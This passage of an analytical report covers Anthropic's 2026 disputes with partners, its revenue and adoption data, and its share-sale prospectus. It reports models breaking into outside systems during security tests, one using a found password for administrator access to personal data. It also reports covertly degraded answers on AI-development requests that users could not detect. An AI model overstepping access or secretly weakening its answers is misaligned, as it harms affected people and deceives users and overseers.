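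On Monday 20 April, at an event run by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, a Figma director asked the company's chief executive, Dylan Field, about his relationship with Anthropic. Field called Krieger "awesome on the board", but said of Anthropic, "They were not consistently candid in their communications" (Konrad, 2026, *How A Board Departure And Product Launch Sparked An Anthropic And Figma*). People in Silicon Valley would have recognised the phrase, because OpenAI's board used nearly the same words when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Konrad also reported that Anthropic had not expected a quarrel.

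A team cannot build a product like Claude Design in three days, so Krieger must have sat on Figma's board while his colleagues were working on it. That is awkward even for a director who keeps both companies' secrets. Field's praise suggests he did not blame Krieger personally.

Figma's shares had been up as much as 5.6% on the day Anthropic launched Claude Design. They then fell to $19.03, down 6.4%, according to Reuters' *Figma slides after Anthropic unveils Claude Design* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Figma and Adobe shares fall after Anthropic releases design tool* (2026) put the day's loss at 6.9%, against 1.5% for Adobe. The launch probably caused the fall, since the reversal was so sudden. But at $19.03 Figma's shares had lost 49.1% since January, or about $18 each, and only about $1.30 of that came on the day of the launch.

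Anthropic and Figma kept adding features that moved each further into the other's business. More than a million people used Claude Design in its first week, by Anthropic's count, and in June the company connected it to more outside software (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic expands Claude Design with new connectors*). A few days later, Figma announced code layers, animation and custom skills for its own AI assistant (Constantin, 2026, *Figma adds code layers to the canvas*).

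Canva welcomed the same product, Claude Design. In Anthropic's launch post, Canva said it was excited to build on the collaboration and to let people bring their drafts into Canva for editing. Such statements are partly advertising, but Canva had been working with Anthropic for two years. It had released a Claude connector in July 2025, and millions of people had since made Canva designs inside Claude, according to The Next Web's *Canva becomes the design layer inside Claude with new Anthropic partnership*.

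People who start a presentation in Claude and finish it in Canva become Canva users, but those who design an app in Claude Design and send it to Claude Code may never open Figma. Canva is also at risk. The Next Web warned that people will have less need to finish their designs in Canva if Claude becomes able to produce publication-ready work unaided.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, which described the model's abilities and safeguards. One paragraph disclosed that Anthropic had limited the model's help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that these limits were "not visible to the user". A researcher asking for help could get an answer that looked normal but that Anthropic had deliberately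 made worse. On other restricted subjects, including biology and computer security, users saw a notice when a weaker model took over.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The share would have been much higher for people who build AI models. They also couldn't tell which answers had been affected, so they didn't know whether a poor answer came from the limits or from Fable 5's lack of ability. Researchers complained that this made the model's abilities harder to evaluate, according to 凤凰网.

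Critics accused Anthropic of anticompetitive behaviour because it did not apply the limits to itself. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to create competing AI systems, and it defended the hidden limits as enforcement of that rule. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai replied that if the goal was to slow AI's improvement of itself, the lab with the best model should stop using that model to improve AI and let everyone else have it. He argued that Anthropic had chosen the opposite, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic's power over others would grow.

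Some critics were people Anthropic might have expected to support it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, which backed Anthropic in court against the Pentagon. He called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, imagined Claude telling an Alzheimer's researcher, "I'm becoming a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part."

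Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, thought the policy made Anthropic look "anti-science" and objected mainly to the secrecy. But in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* he accepted the visible filters on biology and computer security, writing that Anthropic was entitled to impose them and was being consistent, even though they frustrated users.

Anthropic agreed within a day to end the secrecy. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." From that week, users would see when a flagged request went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and developers connecting their own software would get a reason for each refusal. Fable 5 went offline on 12 June because of the export order, so users had the hidden version for at most three days.

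Anthropic kept the restriction. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that it did not want, for example, foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips. It added that most coding and machine-learning work was unaffected. This is a reasonable defence of blocking requests about Chinese chips, but a weaker defence of refusing an American academic training a language model. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) thought it would be much better to drop this kind of refusal entirely.

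Anthropic may also have lost one supporter in court over the dispute. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was among the employees of the two companies who had backed its case against the Pentagon in March. AI Catalog, which summarises other outlets' stories, reported that an OpenAI employee was withdrawing his signature after Anthropic changed a policy. It named neither him nor the policy, and cited a report on MSN, so this is weak evidence. If he did withdraw, few colleagues seem to have followed him. *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026) reported that employees of both companies supported Anthropic again that same week, in the California case.

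### Thirty days of stored data

Many businesses use AI models under zero data retention, a contract term that stops the provider from keeping their prompts and the models' answers. Anthropic withdrew that option for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It now keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, even when customers use the models through another company's platform, according to Newswav's *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. It can keep content flagged by its safety systems for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*.

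Anthropic said it stored data for trust and safety. A provider that deletes everything immediately cannot later connect the separate requests that make up an attack or a distillation campaign. But a bank or hospital that has promised its clients confidentiality may be unable to accept a supplier that stores their information, whatever the reason.

Microsoft, both a partner and a competitor of Anthropic, blocked Fable 5 in the internal versions of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, while its lawyers studied the new terms. It worried that employees might send customer data or confidential information. Its staff could keep using every other Claude model, because those still came with zero data retention, according to The Free Press Journal. The rule therefore reduced use of Anthropic's best model, but Microsoft's response does not show that it had stopped trusting the company.

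Anthropic promised to delete the data after 30 days "in almost all cases", and not to use it to train new Claude models or for any other purpose unrelated to safety. Its spokesperson also told the Journal that employees could not view the stored conversations. That is hard to reconcile with keeping flagged content for two years to allow time for investigations, unless those investigations are fully automated.

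In August OpenAI said it might be able to avoid this trade-off. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrow warning signal. If it works, OpenAI can offer cautious businesses an option that Anthropic does not. But only early customers were trying it two months after Fable 5's launch, so Anthropic may have had no equally good alternative in June.

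### From flat fees to metered use

Individual subscribers pay Anthropic a fixed monthly fee to use Claude within usage limits. Developers who connect their own software through its programming interface, or API, pay for what they use. A fixed fee is profitable if most subscribers use less computing power than they pay for. AI agents make that less likely because they can call a model repeatedly for hours while their owner does something else.

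Outside tools such as OpenClaw let subscribers run agents like these on fixed-fee plans. In April Anthropic stopped including such use in the fee and pushed it towards the API and paid add-ons. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as saying that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Anthropic had already tightened caps on use at busy times.

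Anthropic partly relented in May. Paid plans would again cover outside agent tools, but through a separate monthly credit. OpenAI took the opportunity to court heavy users with Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

Anthropic was short of computing power. Amodei said that month that the company had planned for tenfold growth but was seeing revenue and usage grow at a rate of 80 times a year. But Axios pointed out that metering also gave Anthropic more control over its prices and profit margins. Metering also favoured Claude Code, which subscribers could use within their ordinary allowance, whereas their OpenClaw use was limited to a separate credit. The change could have disadvantaged competitors even if Anthropic made it only to save capacity.

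### Cursor and the problem of a competing supplier

Cursor makes a program for writing code with AI and pays Anthropic for access to Claude. In February 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code, which competes with Cursor.

Suppose Anthropic charges Cursor $100 for the Claude usage needed to serve one programmer for a month, and providing that usage costs Anthropic $50. Cursor has to charge more than $100 to make any money. Anthropic can sell the same service through Claude Code for $90 and still make $40. If Cursor matches that price, it loses $10 on every programmer. This can happen whenever Anthropic sells directly to programmers for less than it charges Cursor, even if it doesn't treat Cursor badly.

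A supplier also decides who gets a new model and when, writes the terms of use, and can see which kinds of work customers pay for most. The hidden limits on Fable 5 made these advantages look more threatening. According to The Decoder, some developers feared that Anthropic would next restrict ordinary features of AI apps to keep the best technology for its own products.

Claude Code eventually passed both Cursor and GitHub Copilot in revenue. Quinn Slack, a longtime Anthropic customer who runs the coding startup Amp, warned that if a single company won the model race, it could "push around and stomp" its customers. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz had predicted in April that only the developers of the most powerful models would be able to use them. Both had a commercial interest, since Slack competes with Claude Code and Casado sits on Cursor's board.

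By June 2026, Anthropic had introduced 13 tools for particular industries or kinds of work, including products for law, finance and small business. It used to warn customers before launching something that might compete with them but no longer always did, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders*. The lack of warning may damage a partnership more than the competition itself does, because a customer that knows what is coming can change its plans.

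Drug companies had a similar worry. BetaKit reported that Anthropic announced it would begin developing medicines itself, while naming Sanofi and Novo Nordisk among its clients. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, said on television that businesses should wonder whether they were paying AI labs twice, once in fees and once in data. Anthropic's promise not to train on the stored data addresses part of this concern, but it doesn't cover what Anthropic's engineers learn when they help a customer set up Claude, which Semafor compared to reconnaissance.

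At a venture capital event in Massachusetts, someone asked Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, why customers should trust the company not to steal their business. He called it "a fair question", since Anthropic sells both models and applications. He added that "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor" and that Anthropic was not trying to replace whole markets.

Some evidence supports his view. Harvey sells AI software to lawyers and competes with Claude for Legal. Its co-founder said its platform was processing fourteen times as much text as six months earlier. That measures use, not profit, but Harvey was evidently not losing its customers. Brookings thought investors had probably overreacted when they sold shares in companies such as Thomson Reuters after Anthropic entered those companies' markets. It argued that most law and finance firms will not build critical software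 themselves and will still want an outside vendor to check it.

The Decoder compared Anthropic to Microsoft and Google, which used their dominant platforms to favour their own apps and were later found by courts to be illegal monopolists. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Anthropic's customers could still go elsewhere. Some app makers responded to the new tools by offering a choice of models, which also gave them a way to leave. But a coding startup that switched to OpenAI would still be competing with its supplier, since OpenAI sells Codex to the same programmers.

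### How many customers felt this way?

Anthropic had hundreds of thousands of business customers, but only about a dozen named people describe these disputes, and several of them had no contract with Anthropic. Reporters looked for companies with complaints and had little reason to write about satisfied customers. Other unhappy customers may have kept quiet because they depended on Claude. These cases could therefore exaggerate or understate how common the distrust was, and collecting more of them would not show which.

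The Decoder, PYMNTS and AI Catalog all drew on reporting by The Information, so their articles don't independently confirm one another. The complaints came mostly from companies that make software or AI models, which Anthropic was most likely to compete with. An insurer using Claude to process claims had much less reason to fear competition. A survey asking a random sample of customers the same questions about Anthropic and OpenAI would be needed to show how widespread the distrust was.

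Will Wilson, who runs the code-testing startup Antithesis, told Semafor that companies had to send their intellectual property to AI labs to stay competitive, and that it was uncomfortable to give it to someone who might be trying to replace them. But he also said he was "not scared of Anthropic" and loved Fable 5.

### The SpaceX deal

While these partners were complaining, Anthropic made a deal with a competitor. In early May, SpaceX agreed to provide all the capacity of its Colossus 1 data centre, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The deal was meant to relieve the shortage of computing capacity that had led to the usage limits.

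Two weeks later SpaceX revealed the price in the prospectus for its own share sale. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months, for capacity at Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total. The monthly fee was nearly a third of Anthropic's monthly revenue, judging by the run rate it announced that month.

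On 9 June The Information reported that Broadcom, another supplier, would help finance chip deals for Anthropic and OpenAI through a fund with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. The fund would start with a $35 billion commitment led by Apollo.

These deals show that a direct competitor would rent Anthropic an entire data centre, but not that suppliers trusted it more than Figma did, since they have an obvious reason to work with a company that pays them this much. Anthropic now depends on a competitor for computing power, much as Cursor depends on Anthropic for Claude. Either side can end the SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion of the $45 billion is firmly committed at any time. If Elon Musk decides that xAI needs the chips more, Anthropic will have three months to replace them.

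## Revenue, spending and usage data

Most of the partners who complained about Anthropic did not say whether they had stopped paying it. The company's revenue and its customers' payment records are better evidence on that point.

### Run rates and recognised revenue

Before its prospectus came out, Anthropic published its revenue only as run rates. Willison (2026) collected its statements, which gave run rates of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, over $30 billion on 6 April and over $47 billion in May. In August it told shareholders that July's figure was $65 billion, according to Hammond's *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Financial Times, 2026). A stock-market filing gave a figure of about $81 billion for 31 October, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

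In a later post, Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters Breakingviews account of the formula. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and a month's subscriptions by 12, then adds the two.

Recognised revenue is what a company earned in a period under accounting rules. Sacra, a research firm that estimates technology companies' finances, lists Anthropic's recognised revenue as reported in the prospectus. The quarterly figures are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

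| Period | Run rate announced by Anthropic | Recognised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $9 billion at the end of the year | $4.6 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Over $30 billion on 6 April | $4.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Over $47 billion in May | $11.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $65 billion in July | $17.0 billion |
| October 2026 | About $81 billion on 31 October | Not yet reported |

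The quarterly revenue and run-rate figures are reasonably consistent. Four times the second quarter's revenue is $46 billion, close to the May run rate, and four times the third quarter's is $68 billion, between the July and October run rates. Sacra's estimate of $80 billion for the end of October is also close to the company's figure.

Revenue comparisons with other labs are less reliable because a lab that sells through a cloud company can count either everything the customer pays (gross revenue) or only the part it keeps (net revenue). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) advised investors to use net revenue for this reason, though it described Anthropic's growth as exceptional by either measure.

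### A slowdown that began before the July backlash

Anthropic's run rate grew about 33% a month from the end of December to the end of July, then about 8% a month from July to October. From those two figures alone, a reader might conclude that customers had begun to leave around the time of the open letter and the Journal's article.

But most of the slowdown came earlier. If the $47 billion figure dates from mid-May, growth was about 44% a month until then and about 14% a month from then to the end of July. Some of the partners' grievances, such as the hidden limits on Fable 5, fall in that second period, as does the export order, which Hammond gives as the main reason for a weak June.

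Rising revenue also doesn't rule out that Anthropic lost business. Had growth continued at 14% a month after July, the run rate would have reached about $96 billion by the end of October, $15 billion more than it did. Resentful customers could account for some of the difference. However, 14% a month is nearly fivefold growth in a year, which few companies of any size sustain, and the size of any shortfall depends on the baseline. Anthropic had told investors to expect a run rate above $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and it reached $65 billion. The most optimistic investors had hoped for more than $80 billion, Hammond reported, so by their standard the result was disappointing.

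Growth in recognised revenue also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Adding that money back would raise growth only to 52%, so lower prices explain little of the slowdown.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put more weight on the models. He wrote that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's new Astra model was impressive, and Fable 5 had problems over data retention. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Of these reasons, only data retention was among the Journal's complaints. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, but *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the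 company's filing warned growth might slow.

Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% on 30 September, which makes a mass departure of customers very unlikely. Companies usually calculate this figure by comparing what their customers from a year earlier spend now with what they spent then, counting those who left as zero. On that definition, a group that had been spending $100 was now spending about $900. Big customers dominate the figure, so many small ones could leave without much effect on it. It also covers a whole year, including the rapid growth of the spring.

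The number of large customers also rose. More than 1,900 had spent over $1 million in the twelve months to September, compared with the roughly 500 that Anthropic reported in February. The September figure can include former customers, which weakens it as evidence. A customer that spent $2 million in the spring and cancelled in August would still be counted.

### How many businesses kept paying

The best outside evidence comes from Ramp, which provides American businesses with payment cards and expense software. Its AI Index covers more than 85,000 of these businesses and counts one as an adopter if it paid for any AI product in a given month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The index therefore measures actual purchases rather than what executives report in interviews.

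The first row below comes from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in April. The later figures are from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, and from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI | Anthropic's lead, in points |
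|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | −21.5 |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | 2.1 |
| June 2026 | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 |
| July 2026 | 43.5% | 39.7% | 3.8 |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 |

Ramp's April figures are hard to compare with its June figures because it probably changed its data or method. Ramp described OpenAI as essentially flat in June, so to account for the jump since April, OpenAI would have had to gain about seven points in May alone, after losing nearly three in April.

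In the three months after July, Anthropic gained 1.3 points and OpenAI gained 0.9, so Anthropic's lead over its main rival grew. Anthropic was adding customers far more slowly than in the spring, but there is no sign that more were leaving than joining.

The Decoder pointed out that the index counts paying businesses regardless of how much they spend, so a business that cut its Claude bill from $50,000 to $20 would still count as a customer. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* explains that the index also understates Google's share, which was 4.7% in February, because many businesses get its Gemini models as part of an office software package.

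The sample probably overstates Anthropic's share too. In *What drives AI adoption?*, Kharazian found that 66% of venture-backed firms paid Anthropic and 59% paid OpenAI. Anthropic also led in information, finance and professional services, while OpenAI led in every other sector. Any sample with too many startups will therefore exaggerate Anthropic's share of American business as a whole.

This bias is useful, however, for testing the Journal's story. The founders and software executives who complained to the paper run the kind of company that Ramp's data cover best. If such companies had been abandoning Claude in large numbers, the index should have shown it. Ara Kharazian, the economist who runs the index, also had no obvious wish to flatter Anthropic. Axios noted that he published his April figures with a list of reasons to be "bearish" on the company.

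Surveys are less useful. Benaich notes that nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey in May and June 2026 reported regular AI use at their organisations, but more than a third worked at companies with over $1 billion in revenue, and the figure covers AI in general rather than Claude specifically. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 American decision-makers about their companies' AI, but according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* it invests in Anthropic, so it stands to gain from results that favour the company.

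Businesses brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in late 2025, so consumers matter less to it. The Pentagon dispute seems to have helped Anthropic with consumers, as Claude briefly topped the US App Store. App Store rankings reflect recent downloads and don't show how many of these people kept using Claude, paid for it or trusted Anthropic more than its rivals.

### Customers who traded down

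The Journal's sources were right that companies were turning to cheaper models, but many of the cheaper models were Anthropic's own.

Ramp found that a month after Fable 5 returned, it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending there. These figures come from businesses that use Ramp's token-tracking tool, which are more technical than its other customers, so Ramp thought Fable 5's true share was probably even lower. By late August, businesses were spending more on Claude Opus 5, launched a month earlier, than on Fable 5, according to Hammond. Anthropic said that Opus 5 came close to Fable 5 at half the price.

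The analysts and Anthropic investors who spoke to Hammond thought price was the main thing holding Fable 5 back, and that older models could handle most business work. Kharazian told Hammond that data-retention rules had also held it back. The spending data support the interviews on this point. Businesses disliked the rules enough to change what they bought. But a company that buys Opus 5 instead of Fable 5 because of the rules is still Anthropic's customer.

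Across the market, the average price businesses paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Some companies had made a standard model the default for all their staff. Spending by the top 1% of businesses fell 9.7% in August, to a median of $7,205 per employee a month, though Ramp warned that many engineers take August off and that the estimate is volatile. By October the median had risen to $10,200.

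That recovery matters because 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the whole group. Most of that 1% are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. If a few hundred of them moved their work elsewhere, Anthropic could lose a lot of revenue while its share of businesses hardly changed.

OpenAI was the most likely to benefit from any such move. People who spoke to Hammond said its annualised revenue had risen 35% between the start of July and late August, to over $40 billion. Kharazian attributed the reversal to the quality of OpenAI's new model and Fable 5's poor sales. He found that businesses' spending on tokens in October rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. SpaceX's AI division was also growing quickly, with 6.3% of businesses paying it, up from 4.1% in September.

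Anthropic's own October figure is much better than Ramp's. Its revenue averaged roughly $5.8 billion a month in August and September, and its run rate at the end of October implies over $6.7 billion a month. Ramp's data may not include the customers responsible for most of that growth, such as foreign companies and very large ones that pay in other ways. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million with Anthropic in the previous year.

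### Movement to open-weight models

In June, Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). He thought some open models were as good as the expensive ones.

The price gap is large. Suppose a company uses AI to answer 100,000 customer-service messages a month. Each message takes 7,500 tokens of input (the message itself, the customer's history and the relevant help pages) and 2,500 tokens of output, including the model's reasoning. That comes to 750 million tokens in and 250 million out. The list prices for the two Claude models are from Fortune (2026), and the price for the cheap models is from Tunguz, who looked at the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models.

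| Model | Price per million tokens | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 in, $50 out | $20,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 in, $25 out | $10,000 |
| Six most-used models on OpenRouter, August | $0.50 for input and output combined | $500 |

Real bills are often lower. Businesses on Ramp paid roughly $10 per million tokens for Fable 5, half the average price in this example, perhaps because their work involved more input and less output. By Tunguz's measure, the cheap models had 77% of the quality of the best ones. That may be good enough for customer service, whose share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

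Those six models accounted for 80% of the volume in the week of 10 August. But OpenRouter's users have set themselves up to switch easily between models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most customers, and its data leaves out large companies that buy directly from Anthropic. Volume is also a misleading measure of revenue, because at these prices Fable 5 would need only one-fortieth of a cheap model's tokens to earn as much.

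Ramp estimates the use of open-weight models by counting businesses that pay platforms such as OpenRouter. These businesses made up 4.5% of those that spent money on AI in January, 5.8% in June and 6.4% in August. The method can overcount, because the platforms also sell closed models, and it misses companies that download a model and run it themselves. That omission may partly explain why Ramp's figures are so far below the estimate Senator Cotton cited, that nearly 80% of American startups build on Chinese models. That estimate also covers only startups, which are a small and unusual part of American business.

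The most useful figure for judging whether customers left is the share of businesses using these platforms that also paid Anthropic, which was 93.2% in June. The share that also paid OpenAI was 85.8%. These businesses spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the typical business buying AI. They seem to have added cheap models for some tasks and kept Claude for others. Ramp concluded from its August data that open-weight and Chinese models were not behind the fall in spending.

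The overlap could hide a gradual loss of business. A company that moves half its work to a Chinese model and keeps Claude for the rest still counts toward the 93.2%. Because these businesses spend so much, the change would affect Anthropic's revenue before it showed up in a count of customers. Ramp acknowledged in August that the labs' growth would increasingly have to come from advanced users, who were spending more on open models.

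## The prospectus and the share sale

Anthropic had to describe what it saw as its own weaknesses, which payment records don't show, in its prospectus before it could sell shares to the public. Under American securities law, buyers can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sell the shares if the final version misstates something important or leaves out a fact investors needed. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The people who complained about Anthropic to reporters in July faced no comparable risk.

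The law also encourages companies to warn about almost everything. Shareholders have a weaker case if the company warned them about what went wrong, so lawyers write the list of risk factors as broadly as they can. A warning that something "could" happen is therefore poor evidence that the company expects it. Statements about past events are better evidence, because investors can sue a company for presenting something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Anthropic had to state on the cover that the securities regulator had not judged whether the prospectus was accurate.

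### From the leaked version to the public one

Press reports in late September and early October drew on a version of the prospectus that was not public. Anthropic (2026) announced the public filing on 26 October, with the price and number of shares still to come. It added third-quarter results on 2 November and a price range on 10 November.

The public prospectus closely matched the leaked version on the conflict with Washington. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the leaked version, quotes a warning that the government's actions could cause "significant reputational harm". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the same phrase from the public filing.

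### Hostility from Washington

Anthropic told investors that its positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". As Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, the company thought such criticism could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble getting visas for its staff. It also listed existing problems, including the court case over the Pentagon's designation and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Anthropic did not name President Trump, who had attacked Amodei online in September as a "perfect little angel". The company said it expected to keep backing political groups and speaking out about AI policy.

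Companies that sell to governments often warn about losing their favour. SpaceX told its investors that good relations with US agencies were critical, and that it could lose existing business and new contracts if those relations worsened, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Anthropic gets less than 1% of its annual revenue from government agencies, so it could lose all of that work without much damage. It was worried instead that Washington's hostility would drive away its other customers. They might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts, Nolan reported.

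Anthropic had told the San Francisco court that more than 100 customers were already worried and that the restrictions could cost it billions of dollars. In the prospectus it wrote only that it "may experience material revenue losses" because of Trump's order and the Pentagon's designation. A judge had lifted most of the restrictions in between, which may explain the milder wording. Anthropic also needed to show the judge serious harm, whereas in the prospectus it had to disclose the risk without scaring off investors.

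### The mission and its dangers

Nolan counts about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives their length as 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta.

Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research. It disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, used it to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. These are probably the incidents that Anthropic had blamed on a misconfigured test in its letter to Congress. Anthropic told investors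 it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of share sales, while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Both judgements are reasonable, because Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies going public, and Mowshowitz was comparing the filing with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but Mowshowitz found only brief mentions of that possibility in the filing.

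Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals unless AI took over the work of improving AI, and that it would not slow down on its own, although it would let outside evaluators in. According to Rijo, Anthropic added in the November amendment that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. So the company was asking the public to help pay for the process that Amodei wanted governments to slow. This is consistent with his view that one lab slowing down alone would achieve little. It also supports the complaint of the safety advocates who broke with him that Anthropic is speeding up the race.

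### Partners, suppliers and large customers

Anthropic warned that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could attract the attention of competition authorities. The first three also develop their own AI models, and Google's Gemini is one of Claude's main competitors. Rijo reported that Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud was about $121.3 billion in the November amendment, up from $114.5 billion a week earlier. The new figure is about 14% of everything Anthropic had promised to spend.

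Several partners also wanted to own more of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), citing Quartz, reports that Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of stock privately at the public offering price. At $83 a share, that is about 313 million shares, or 2.4% of the company.

Google, Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft had all signed the open-weights letter, and the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft had criticised Amodei, directly or indirectly. Their agreement to invest is among the best evidence that Anthropic kept its partners despite these disputes, but it is much weaker evidence that they liked or trusted the company. All seven sell chips, parts or computing power that Anthropic needs, directly or through others, so Anthropic would spend some of their money on what they sell.

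Anthropic also depends on large customers. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, but the biggest 250 or so together brought in at least $2.5 billion, and probably much more. Anthropic acknowledged that customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Mowshowitz noted that it also discussed the trouble over storing Fable 5 users' data, so at least one of the complaints in the Journal's July article was serious enough to put before investors.

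### $895 billion in commitments

Anthropic left the total of its spending commitments blank in the prospectus, which probably explains why the reported figures differ so much. One was $518 billion. Mills put the total at $750 billion on the day the prospectus came out, and Mowshowitz put it at roughly $800 billion two days later. In the November amendment, Anthropic gave a total of about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing. That total included deals signed after September.

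Anthropic will spend this money over about two decades, according to Rijo. Spread evenly, that is about $45 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, enough to cover such payments, but the company would have to meet all its other costs from the rest. The payments may be much larger in some years than others.

The greater danger is that customers can leave faster than Anthropic can cancel its orders. Some of its agreements require minimum payments even if demand falls. Mills explains that missing certain payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements too. It might then have to repay debts early and could lose access to data centres, making it harder to serve its remaining customers.

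Ordering too little computing capacity is also expensive. Anthropic admitted that it had underestimated its needs in the past. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. It blamed these contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, for turning the second quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

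Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before the sale at $131 billion, out of $141 billion raised since the company began. The public sale raised about $81 billion, but roughly $2 billion went to existing shareholders selling their own shares. The other $79 billion, with $26 billion from the partners, would bring Anthropic's cash to roughly $236 billion, a little over a quarter of the commitments. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or more share sales. The investors who privately complained about Amodei therefore had some power over him, since they could refuse to buy shares the next time the company needed money.

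### Who controls Anthropic

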